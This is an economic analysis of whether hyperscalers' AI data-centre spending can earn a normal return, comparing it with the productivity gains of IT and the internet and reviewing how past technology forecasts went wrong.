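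Both the lifespan and the return are debatable. If 68% of the spending goes on equipment that lasts six years, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, and the rest on buildings and power connections that last 30, one year's spending needs to return only $144 billion a year. A 10% return is roughly what some lenders get. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI firms an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, which comes to about 10% if the benchmark is 4%. Shareholders take more risk than lenders and usually want more. Wachter and Wachter assume 15%.

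The $755 billion is also a little out of date. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the October forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. Adding the $65 billion Oracle expected to spend brings the five-company total to around $800 billion and raises the required income to about $1.1 trillion a year.

### Comparing the income with the gain

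If AI raises American productivity as much as IT did, the gain in the tenth year is about $2.6 trillion. Investors would need 40% of it to earn their 10% return. Each row below the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Income needed for one year's spending | Income needed if the spending continues | Share of $2.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $755 billion a year, six-year life, 10% return | $173 billion | $1.04 trillion | 40% |
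| Four-year life | $238 billion | $0.95 trillion | 37% |
| 15% return | $199 billion | $1.20 trillion | 46% |
| Only the spending above its 2022 level | $138 billion | $0.83 trillion | 32% |
| Spending at the 2027 estimate of $1.09 trillion | $250 billion | $1.50 trillion | 58% |

The fourth row roughly removes spending unrelated to AI. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 on things like warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, and they presumably still need to spend money on them.

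The comparison with American GDP overstates the burden, because the hyperscalers sell all over the world. World GDP is nearly four times American GDP. If every country gained as much relative to its GDP as America, the world would gain about $9.8 trillion, and investors would need only 11% of it. Most countries would gain less, because they have less finance and software for AI to improve. If the rest of the world gained half as much relative to GDP, the world would gain $6.2 trillion in total, and investors would need 17% of it.

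An internet-sized boost would be worth only $1.3 trillion a year after five years. Companies that keep spending at the 2026 rate need income of $1.04 trillion, which is 80% of that, and they need most of it before most of the American gain has arrived.

Sellers also have running costs, such as electricity and staff, so customers have to pay more than the required income. If those costs took 40% of revenue, sellers would need $1.73 trillion in revenue to have $1.04 trillion left. The 40% is an invented figure, and the calculation ignores taxes on profit.

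### How much do a technology's makers keep?

The best-known estimate of value capture comes from Yale economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total benefit of new technology in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001. By his estimate, an innovator initially keeps about 7% of the savings from an invention, and competitors then erode that profit by around 20% a year. Customers get nearly all the rest through lower prices.

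Nordhaus's 2.2% includes only profit above the normal return, which is what investors could have earned by putting the same money into something else. The gap between the 2.2% and the 40% therefore doesn't show that AI investors have no chance. Suppose a company raises $100 at a normal return of 10% and buys equipment that lasts one year. If the equipment earns $110 after running costs, the company can repay the $100 and give its investors their 10%, and Nordhaus would count nothing. If it earns $115, he would count $5.

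The $1.04 trillion covers only the cost of the equipment and a normal return on it, both of which Nordhaus left out of his estimate. Adding his 2.2% of a $2.6 trillion gain, or $57 billion, would raise the investors' total share from 40% to 42%. His estimate therefore gives no reason to expect AI investors to lose money, though it does cast doubt on share prices that assume they will earn far more than a normal return for decades.

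The history of IT is a closer comparison for the 40%. Using growth accounting, Oliner and colleagues attributed about half of the extra growth from IT between 1995 and 2006 to the use of more equipment, measured by the income that equipment earned. So it wouldn't be unusual for the owners of AI equipment to receive 40% of the gain.

Most AI equipment belongs to a few companies that have to collect the money from customers, whereas a supermarket that bought computers in 1998 kept whatever the computers earned and didn't need to persuade anyone to pay for their use. AI investors would need about a trillion dollars a year after running costs. Mobile operators take in a trillion dollars a year, and they need most of the adults on earth as customers to do it.

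Even if AI models become interchangeable, as Evans expects, investors could still earn a normal return. Companies stop building data centres when they expect to lose money on them, and as old chips wear out, prices recover until new ones are worth buying. But if companies have built too much capacity, prices can fall far below what investors need in the meantime, because a company with idle chips is better off renting them out for slightly more than the cost of electricity than leaving them unused. Whether investors can get 40% of the gain may depend more on how much they build than on their power over customers.

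### What AI companies earn now

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to a company filing with American regulators cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

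Together they come to $131 billion, or an eighth of the $1.04 trillion. If their combined revenue doubled every year, it would reach that figure in three years, though much of that revenue would be spent on running costs. The $131 billion leaves out a lot of AI revenue. Google sells its own models, for example, and Meta uses AI to sell more advertising without charging anyone separately for it.

Adding the hyperscalers' sales of computing power to the laboratories' revenue to fill the gap would count some spending twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of it for computing, customers have spent $100 on AI, not $160.

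Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that Anthropic told investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. That was about twelve times as much as a year earlier, an increase of 1,127% according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). October's run rate was a fifth above the third quarter's average. But the filing includes a warning that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

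In October, OpenAI told investors that its revenue run rate was $50 billion, $20 billion below an earlier indication, as reported in The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). It still expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. By the end of November, the run rate hadn't moved in two months, and results for the quarter were nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections. The run rate would have to grow by 40% in December to meet the target.

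Revenue also differs from profit. Anthropic was profitable in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs, but 24/7 Wall St. reports an operating loss of $567 million. A laboratory that only breaks even can still be good for investors in data centres, because the computing power it rents from them is among its largest costs. The hyperscalers' returns depend on whether the laboratories can keep paying.

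Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, so it has to keep growing just to cover commitments it has already made.

Companies' own estimates of the market are a poor guide to future revenue. Wachter and Wachter note that SpaceX put the AI market at $26.5 trillion when it filed to sell shares in May 2026. Of that, $22.7 trillion was another organisation's estimate of the entire digital economy.

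### Working backwards from the spending

The calculations so far start with a size for AI and test whether it can support the spending. Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School and an employee of the investment firm Point72, instead assume that the hyperscalers know what they are doing and work out how productive AI must be for the spending to be worthwhile.

Their model divides the economy into two sectors: AI, which covers everything the five hyperscalers' capital helps to produce, and everything else. Output in each sector depends on its capital and its productivity. Occasionally the AI sector's productivity suddenly jumps in a boom. This makes existing equipment more valuable, so companies buy more of it until the last dollar they invest earns only the required return. In the model, the amount of capital they want rises in exact proportion to productivity, so if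 they want twice as much capital, they must believe that productivity has doubled.

The size of the boom then follows from how much the companies spend:

b = (I ÷ K + 1 − d) ÷ (1 + 3 × d)

- b is the number by which the boom multiplies AI-sector productivity.
- I is total spending from 2024 to 2027, which is $2,452 billion.
- K is the capital the companies had before the boom. The model puts it at $620 billion, the amount that 2022's spending of $155 billion would just maintain.
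- d is the share of capital that wears out each year, which is 25%.

The result is (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75, or about 2.7. The $2,452 billion is what the companies spend over four years in the model's simplified timeline. In the first year, they spend $155 billion to replace what has worn out and another $1,047 billion to reach the new level, followed by about $417 billion in each of the next three years to maintain the larger stock.

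The real companies increased their spending gradually, so more of it went to expansion and less to replacement than the formula assumes. Wachter and Wachter say allowing for this would make the boom larger. But some of the spending may be preparation for later advances, which would make the boom that has already happened smaller.

#### From 2.7 times to 5% of GDP

The 2.7-fold rise in productivity applies only to the AI sector, which made up 3.1% of the model's economy before the boom. Once the companies have bought the capital they want, the sector's output also rises 2.7-fold. This adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year over 2024–2030.

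Aghion and Bunel's figure for the IT wave was also 0.8 points. So the hyperscalers are spending about as much as rational investors would if AI were having the same effect as IT, and far more than Acemoglu's forecast of 0.7% over a decade would justify.

Wachter and Wachter's largest results come from assuming a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and because forecasts of when AI will match human abilities differ widely.

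| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Only the 5% comes from the investment data. The 20% and 58% come from adding further booms, and the companies' spending to date is no evidence of how likely those booms are. The average of about 26% depends mostly on the coin toss used for those odds, so it is a poor measure of what the market expects from AI.

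The moderate scenario should worry chipmakers because investment falls to $441 billion a year, about 40% of the estimate for 2027, even though the companies' judgement is sound and AI turns out to be as big as IT. Companies need to spend heavily to build up their capital, but less to maintain it. The $1.04 trillion calculation assumes that spending continues at the 2026 rate, so it fits a scenario in which AI keeps improving enough to justify expansion.

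#### Two inputs behind the 5%

The model also assumes that owners of capital receive a third of what the AI sector produces, a standard figure for the economy as a whole. Each dollar of AI capital has to earn its owners 40 cents a year, with 15 cents for the return and 25 cents to replace what wears out. Each dollar of capital therefore requires $1.20 of output a year, and an extra $1,047 billion of capital implies roughly $1.26 trillion of extra annual output. If the owners instead received half of what the sector produces, the same spending would imply a third less output.

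The estimate could also be too low, because the model holds output in the rest of the economy fixed. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and saves $3 million, the estimate leaves out the other $2 million.

Spending in 2027 matters even more, since it makes up 44% of the total and hasn't happened yet. If it only matched the 2026 forecast, the boom would be 2.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold, and the addition to GDP would fall from 5.4% to 4.4%. Wachter and Wachter based their estimate for each company on its contracts and plans. The $285 billion estimate for Amazon, for example, relies partly on commitments by OpenAI to use 2 GW of its Trainium chips and by Anthropic to use 5 GW. The estimate therefore partly reflects the laboratories' optimism about their own growth, as well as Amazon's judgement.

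### What if the companies are wrong?

Wachter and Wachter say that their method identifies the boom that managers believe has happened, which may differ from the real one. The managers could be caught up in a bubble, as telecoms executives were in the 1990s. The same formula, applied to spending on fibre in 1999, would also have implied a large productivity boom. If AI proves less useful than expected, customers won't pay for more of it, and the investment will lose money.

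Companies can also invest too little. Managers may avoid risk or stick to familiar plans, and a company with a monopoly may hold back capacity to keep prices high. In either case, AI's economic impact would be larger than the spending suggests. Underinvestment seems less of a concern when spending has roughly doubled in a year, but managers' caution could still have kept it below what AI justifies.

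Each company could be acting sensibly even if together they spend too much. Wachter and Wachter tested this by applying their formula to each company separately, as though it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. They take this as a sign that the companies expect a large boom even if each ignores its rivals.

Oracle's figure is three times Amazon's, though both companies sell computing power to many of the same kinds of customers. Oracle started with much less capital and probably expects to win business from larger rivals. If so, its spending is partly a bet on its market share, and is weak evidence of how productive AI is.

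### The investment race

The BIS model in *The AI investment race* centers on this problem. Each company can spend more to improve its chances of becoming dominant, but part of its gain comes at its rivals' expense.

A textbook contest shows why this leads to overspending. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1,000 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each company does best by spending $160 billion when the others do the same, so together they spend $800 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $200 billion on average, and so expects a profit of $40 billion.

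If all five halved their spending, each would have the same chance of winning and an expected profit of $120 billion. But any one of them could then do better by spending more while the others held back, so the cuts wouldn't last without an enforceable agreement. Each company in this example is rational and well informed. It spends its last dollar because that dollar brings in another dollar of expected revenue, all of which comes from the other four. Wachter and Wachter's method would count this revenue as new output.

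The BIS model is less extreme because extra investment also produces something useful. Under cautious assumptions, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, the level best for society as a whole. If demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices increase sales by less, they invest about three times the efficient amount.

These results can be used to correct the estimate of AI's effect on GDP. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, the addition to GDP is proportional to spending above its 2022 rate. If the efficient amount of that extra spending is two thirds of the actual amount, the addition by 2030 falls from 5.4% to 3.6%. If it is one third, the addition falls to 1.8%, which would make AI's effect a third as big as IT's instead of equal to it. The correction gives only a rough idea of scale because it mixes two models that define AI capital differently.

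The size of the correction depends on whether executives think they are in such a race. Their statements suggest that they do, at least in part. Pichai's remark that under-investing is the greater risk is consistent with a fear of losing a position for good. The market may have room for more than a few winners, since cloud computing has supported several large companies for years and customers can switch between AI models fairly easily. But if executives wrongly expect only a few winners, they will still overspend, and the prize will be smaller than they hoped.

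Recent revenue is consistent with both views. Anthropic's growth shows that customers want much more AI than they did a year ago, which supports the view that productivity has jumped. OpenAI's flat revenue over the same autumn suggests that some of Anthropic's gains may have come from a rival. Both companies have committed to buying computing power because they expect to grow quickly, and the owners of the data centres need both companies to succeed.

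The race also means larger losses if AI disappoints. The BIS used the model to estimate the AI sector's surplus, which is its revenue minus investment and debt payments, for total spending of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion over 2025–2030. The surplus shrinks as spending rises, and can become negative if AI is half as productive as expected. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the hyperscalers alone will have spent $2.2 trillion by the end of 2027. If they continued at the 2027 rate, their spending would reach $5.5 trillion by 2030, which is above the range the BIS examined.

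Debt would add to the losses. AI chips have few other uses, so if a company has to sell them to repay its lenders, the most likely buyers are competitors with the same problem. Forced sales lower the price of everyone's equipment, including equipment that other companies have borrowed against.

So far there is little sign of spare capacity. The four largest spenders invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A shortage is good evidence that the chips installed in 2025 are earning money, but weaker evidence that the chips companies are ordering for 2027 will, because competing companies all respond to the same shortage by ordering more.

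## How forecasts of earlier technologies went wrong

Companies that order chips for 2027 are relying on a forecast of demand. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated demand for new technologies, in one case by a factor of more than 100. Writers often misquote the best-known failures, so it helps to check the original forecasts.

### Forecasts that were too low

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades, attacked the excitement about the internet in *Newsweek* on February 27, 1995. His column now circulates as "Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana", but *Newsweek* printed it under the headline "The Internet? Bah!", according to The 1995 Blog's *Classic off-target essay appeared 20 years ago* (2015). Stoll mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers online, though Amazon's shop opened the same year. He added, in a passage quoted in Hasnain's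 *Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana*, that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, because nobody had a trustworthy way to send money online and the internet had no salespeople.

Stoll described the internet of 1995 fairly well but mistakenly treated its obstacles as permanent. Still, he gave no dates or quantities, and he was partly right. He mocked the prediction that shops would become obsolete, and ten years later Americans still did 97.5% of their retail spending offline, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2005*. Elhefnawy (2022) suggests in *A Generation On* that Stoll would look clear-sighted today if he had argued only what his article's later title claims.

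The economist Paul Krugman made a more precise forecast in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (June 1998). He predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He later remembered writing this for a playful *New York Times Magazine* article set in 2098, but Snopes confirms that it came from a list of ordinary predictions in the technology magazine *Red Herring*. Krugman then said that he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong".

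Krugman also predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other, which was wrong. His economic prediction, which compared the internet with the fax machine, is harder to judge because nobody has measured what the fax machine added to output. He thought underlying productivity growth was 1.5% a year or less, but output per hour grew by about 2.9% a year in 2000–06. Econlib (2014) quotes his later admission that he was wrong to doubt the productivity boom. Even the lowest estimate of the internet's contribution by 2006, about 1% of output per hour, was worth roughly $140 billion a year, probably more than fax machines added. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* defends the economic half of the prediction. Productivity growth fell to 1.0% a year after 2007, so a forecast that the boom would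 be temporary would have held up well.

Krugman's reasoning is more useful to a forecaster than his famous line. Most of his column is about *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Krugman judged that only about a third had happened and concluded that people expect too much of technology. He noted that the successes were mainly in information processing, but he applied his conclusion to the internet, which belongs to that same field.

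The largest error concerns mobile phones. In the usual account, given in WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile subscribers in 2000, and the actual number was 109 million. The newsletter *So What?* gives the same forecast for the whole world. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in the mid-1990s, attribute it to AT&T's Bell Labs. Because these accounts disagree, an analyst can cite the number as an example of early pessimism but shouldn't be confident about who produced it.

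A better-documented forecast was also far too low. In early 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director of the phone company Telephone and Data Systems, predicted that the American mobile phone market would grow to over 2 million subscribers by the end of the century. That seemed boastful at the time, but there were 97 million subscribers in 2000, according to RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008).

Porter and his contemporaries were forecasting demand for a handset that cost $3,000, was as big and heavy as a brick, and cost more than $100 a month to use. By the mid-1990s some phones cost less than $100, and slightly more customers were buying phones for personal use than for business. Forecasters were slow to adjust. On the industry's tenth anniversary in 1993, analysts joked about the early forecasts while publishing new ones that were just as low, according to RCR Wireless News. Corner (2013)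 reports that Australia's national phone company expected 200,000 users within a decade and passed 250,000 in less than three years.

### Forecasts that were too high

In April 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the Associated Press repeated this as a government finding. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, showed in *Internet growth* that this rate was out of date. American traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but since early 1997 it had again been doubling roughly once a year. His estimate was loose because most carriers kept their figures secret, and he counted growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year as doubling.

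Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows 12.5-fold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold in three years for traffic that doubles every year.

Odlyzko also showed that anyone could have caught the error with simple arithmetic. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, but most of them had modems that could carry only 28,000.

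The same check works for AI revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, nearly the rate once claimed for internet traffic. Three more years of such growth would take its annual revenue from $67 billion to about $116 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy today. Anthropic's revenue did grow that fast, but it can't keep doing so for long.

The Commerce Department had not measured the traffic itself. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, a large internet carrier. Odlyzko explained in a later message that for most of 1997–2001, O'Dell and a colleague were talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not traffic on the internet as a whole. By the end of 2000, O'Dell was saying that traffic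 doubled every year while capacity grew eightfold.

Extra capacity did not create much extra demand. Traffic on the Swiss academic network's link to the United States grew by a steady 88% a year. When the network tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic grew faster only briefly. Yet in 2000 the head of Level 3 told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre therefore could not possibly keep up.

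#### Online shopping

Forecasts of online shopping were also too high, but part of the error comes from differences in what people counted. Forrester's *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* (1999) predicted that 49 million American households would spend that sum online. Forrester expected average spending per household to more than triple in five years as people began to buy things like groceries on the web. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, online sales were $76 billion in 2004 and first passed $184 billion in 2011.

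Official retail sales figures exclude travel, as InternetNews' *Gov's E-Commerce Stats Surging* points out. Forrester (2005) later put online sales in 2004 at $141.4 billion with travel and $89.0 billion without it. Forrester's forecast was 2.4 times the official figure. If Forrester meant to include travel, though, the forecast was only 1.3 times its later count of $141.4 billion.

A forecast made a year later shows how much the definition matters. Forrester's *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* (2000) gave that figure for 2005 and estimated sales for 2000 at $44.8 billion. The official total for 2000 was $25.8 billion, according to InternetNews' *U.S. Online Sales Hit $8.69B in 4Q* (2001), and the total for 2005 was $93 billion. Forrester's forecast was 2.9 times the official result, partly because its starting figure was already 1.7 times the official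 one. Overestimated growth contributed about equally, since Forrester expected sales to rise sixfold and official sales rose 3.6-fold.

After the dot-com crash, Forrester forecast the growth of online sales almost exactly. Forrester (2004) predicted sales of $316 billion in 2010, about 2.2 times its count for 2004. Official sales also grew 2.2-fold, to $167 billion. Comparing only the dollar amounts would make the forecast look nearly twice too high, because Forrester's count for 2004 was already nearly twice the official one.

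Forrester had raised its forecasts in the late 1990s partly because earlier ones had been too low. In mid-1997 it predicted that American businesses would trade $327 billion with each other over the internet by 2002. Within 18 months, trade was ahead of this forecast, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester Ecommerce in the Trillions by 2003* (1998), so Forrester raised its forecast to more than a trillion dollars by 2003. The U.S. Department of Commerce also reported in 1999 that electronic commerce had grown faster than almost anyone expected. Forrester's retail forecasts may have overcorrected for this earlier caution, much as Krugman had overcorrected for Kahn and Wiener's optimism.

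The forecast of trade between businesses looks right if it is compared with all electronic sales by manufacturers and wholesalers, which the U.S. Census Bureau put at almost $1.6 trillion in 2003. But much of this trade went through electronic data interchange, an automated ordering system that many firms ran on private networks before the web existed. That system carried 83.5% of merchant wholesalers' electronic sales in 2005. If it carried the same share of all electronic trade between businesses in 2003, only about $260 billion was traded outside it. Sales over the internet were probably higher than that, because some data interchange ran over the internet.

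| Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People won't soon buy books and newspapers online (Stoll) | February 1995 | Amazon's shop opened in 1995, but online sales were only 2.5% of US retail in 2005 |
| By about 2005, the internet has mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine (Krugman) | June 1998 | Productivity grew by about 2.9% a year in 2000–06, for several reasons |
| 900,000 US mobile subscribers in 2000 (McKinsey or Bell Labs) | Early 1980s | 97 million to 109 million |
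| Over 2 million US mobile subscribers by the end of the century (Porter) | Early 1984 | 97 million to 109 million |
| Internet traffic doubles every 100 days (Commerce Department) | April 1998 | It doubled about once a year from 1997 |
| $184 billion of US online retail sales in 2004 (Forrester) | 1999 | $76 billion officially; $141 billion with travel |
| $269 billion of US online retail sales in 2005 (Forrester) | 2000 | $93 billion officially |
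| $316 billion of US online retail sales in 2010 (Forrester) | 2004 | $167 billion officially, with growth as forecast |

### Scoring whole lists of predictions

People still quote Stoll and Krugman because they were wrong, so their predictions can't show how often forecasters fail. A fairer test is to score every prediction on a list.

Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations is a good test of long-range forecasting because they published it 33 years before the deadline. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. About 80% of those in computing and communications were correct, far above the rate in the other fields. Since Kahn and Wiener had called all 100 innovations very likely, they were badly overconfident about the other fields.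 Kay lists failures including undersea colonies and cities lit by artificial moons, and notes that automated grocery stores became technically possible but shoppers didn't want them.

The hit rate depends on who does the scoring. Krugman counted about a third of the same Kahn and Wiener list as correct. Futurists who grade themselves give higher scores. Hines reports about 67% for himself and his colleagues, and says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. The hit rate also depends on how difficult the predictions are. Cold Takes, a blog that scored science-fiction writers' predictions, many of them for 50 years or more ahead, found that Isaac Asimov got about half right and Robert Heinlein about 35%. It rated Asimov's successes as more impressive because they were less obvious.

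*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts in a field did no better than other people. Kahn also predicted technology better than its effects. He correctly expected home computers and pocket phones, but wrongly expected a 30-hour working week with 13 weeks of holiday a year. The claim that AI will be as big as the internet is a prediction about effects, so Wise's findings are the most worrying evidence about its reliability.

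Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate than those over longer ones. Carie Mullins, who co-wrote that paper, had written a related study for the US Defense Department in 2012. It found that quantitative trend methods were better than expert opinion at predicting when something would happen, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

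This doesn't mean that adding numbers makes a forecast better, because forecasters tend to use quantitative methods where they already have good data and a steady trend, which make the future easier to predict by any method. The claim about internet traffic was quantitative, and it was wrong by a factor of about 250 after three years. Researchers also have to interpret vague forecasts before they can score them, and they may disagree about what a forecast means. Mullins warns against forecasts that lack a date, a measure and a testable event, and "AI will be as big as the internet" lacks all three.

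### AI's own record

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software became good at finding particular problems in scans, but in 2025 American hospitals were still hiring radiologists and training new ones. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, interpret unusual cases and advise other doctors. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images and had been wrong about the timing.

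Experts underestimated how soon AI would succeed in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked AI experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000, and only one had been solved when the experts answered. The median expert gave a 60% chance, with a quarter of experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. In November 2026, a year after the paper came out, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems.

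The median expert gave this outcome a 60% chance within 15 years. That estimate wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the outcome came surprisingly early. If the chance had been the same every year, the estimate would imply about a 6% chance in the first year. Most experts presumably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, which would have made success in the first year even less likely.

The panel's forecast for everyday use looks more accurate so far. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030, and it was assisting 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. The share will be about 12% at the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, or about 20% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. So the panel may have been far too cautious about what AI could do, but roughly right or too optimistic about how much people would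 use it at work. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between better methods and wider adoption would explain the difference.

### Which errors a same-size claim prevents

A forecaster can be wrong about how big a technology becomes, when that happens, what people use it for, or who makes money from it. A same-size claim helps most with the first error, because it replaces a guess with something that has already happened. Suppose an analyst in 1984 had predicted that mobile phones would become as common as ordinary telephones. The United States had about 85 million households, and more than nine in ten had a telephone, so the analyst would have forecast about 78 million mobile phones. That is much closer to the 97 million subscribers of 2000 than Porter's forecast of 2 million. But the analyst could just as easily have compared mobile phones with citizens' band radio, a 1970s craze that soon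 faded, and forecast far too few.

The comparison can also make a forecast too low by ruling out any impact larger than the earlier technology's. If AI speeds up research across the economy, a forecast of "as big as the internet" could fall as far short as Porter's forecast did. The internet's economic impact is also uncertain, so any forecast based on it is uncertain too.

Claiming that AI's impact will be as large as an earlier technology's does not prevent errors of timing, and it tempts people to assume that the timing will match too. The $184 billion that Forrester forecast arrived seven years late. To an investor who requires a return of 10% a year, income that arrives seven years late is worth only about half as much, so a forecast can be right about size and still lead to a loss. AI's effects could come sooner or later than the earlier technology's timing would suggest, as the examples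 of the radiologists and the Riemann hypothesis show.

Forecasters often fail to foresee the main use of a technology. Odlyzko notes that the designers of the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, did not list email as a necessary feature, yet it became the network's most important service for two decades. A forecast that AI's economic impact will be as large as the internet's can avoid this mistake because it doesn't have to name any uses. It becomes risky when the forecaster also assumes that AI will make money the way the internet did. For example, advertising pays for web search, but it may not cover a chatbot's higher running costs.

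The claim that AI's effect will be as large as that of the internet or smartphones is most misleading about who profits, because people easily treat a large effect as a reason to buy shares in the companies supplying the technology. AT&T gave up its mobile licences when the government broke it up in the 1980s, then bought McCaw Cellular for about $12 billion in the 1990s to get back into the market. A better forecast of subscriber numbers might have prevented that mistake, but investors could not have used it to predict how poorly the shares of mobile operators and fibre builders would do. AI companies have trouble forecasting even their own market share, as OpenAI's revenue shortfall in the autumn of 2026 showed. An investor could have predicted the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic correctly and still bought shares in the wrong company.

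## Turning one comparison into a range of forecasts

Some past forecasts of new technologies were too high and others too low, so someone who expects AI to be as big as the internet should also estimate the chances that it will be much smaller or much bigger. A forecaster can start with two large surveys, one about AI's importance to society and one about economic growth.

### The Technological Richter Scale

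Nate Silver, a statistician best known for his election forecasts, proposed a scale for ranking technologies in his book *On the Edge*. It has ten levels and borrows two features from the Richter scale for earthquakes. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it, and technologies become rarer towards the top. The blog post thezvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes his definitions at length. The upper levels are:

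| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), video recorders (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | Candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Changed the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
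| 10 | Starts a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

Silver puts the internet at level 8, alongside electricity. His definitions don't mention the smartphone, but the blogger thinks mobile phones belong at 7 and could plausibly be an 8. The experiment that ranked losses against pay cuts implies that the internet is worth between one and ten times as much to users as a smartphone. On a scale where each level is ten times the last, that also puts the smartphone between levels 7 and 8.

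These rankings are rough. Silver also puts blockchains in the 7s and microwave ovens at 6, but the blogger thinks microwave ovens should rank higher than blockchains. When the blogger polled readers, electricity easily beat the internet and cars, although all three are at level 8.

### What the expert panel expects by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AI every month and plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research. They weight the answers so that the sample resembles the group of experts they first set out to reach. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and members of the public.

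Most of the panel's questions have a definite answer, and the organisers pay members partly for accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A member who thinks an event has a 70% chance, and reports that, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, so the member does better by giving their real estimate.

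The question about Silver's scale has no such safeguard. Murphy and colleagues call it "inherently subjective" and will never score it. They also give electricity and cars as examples of level 8 but leave out the internet, so a member who thought AI would match the internet had to guess which level to choose.

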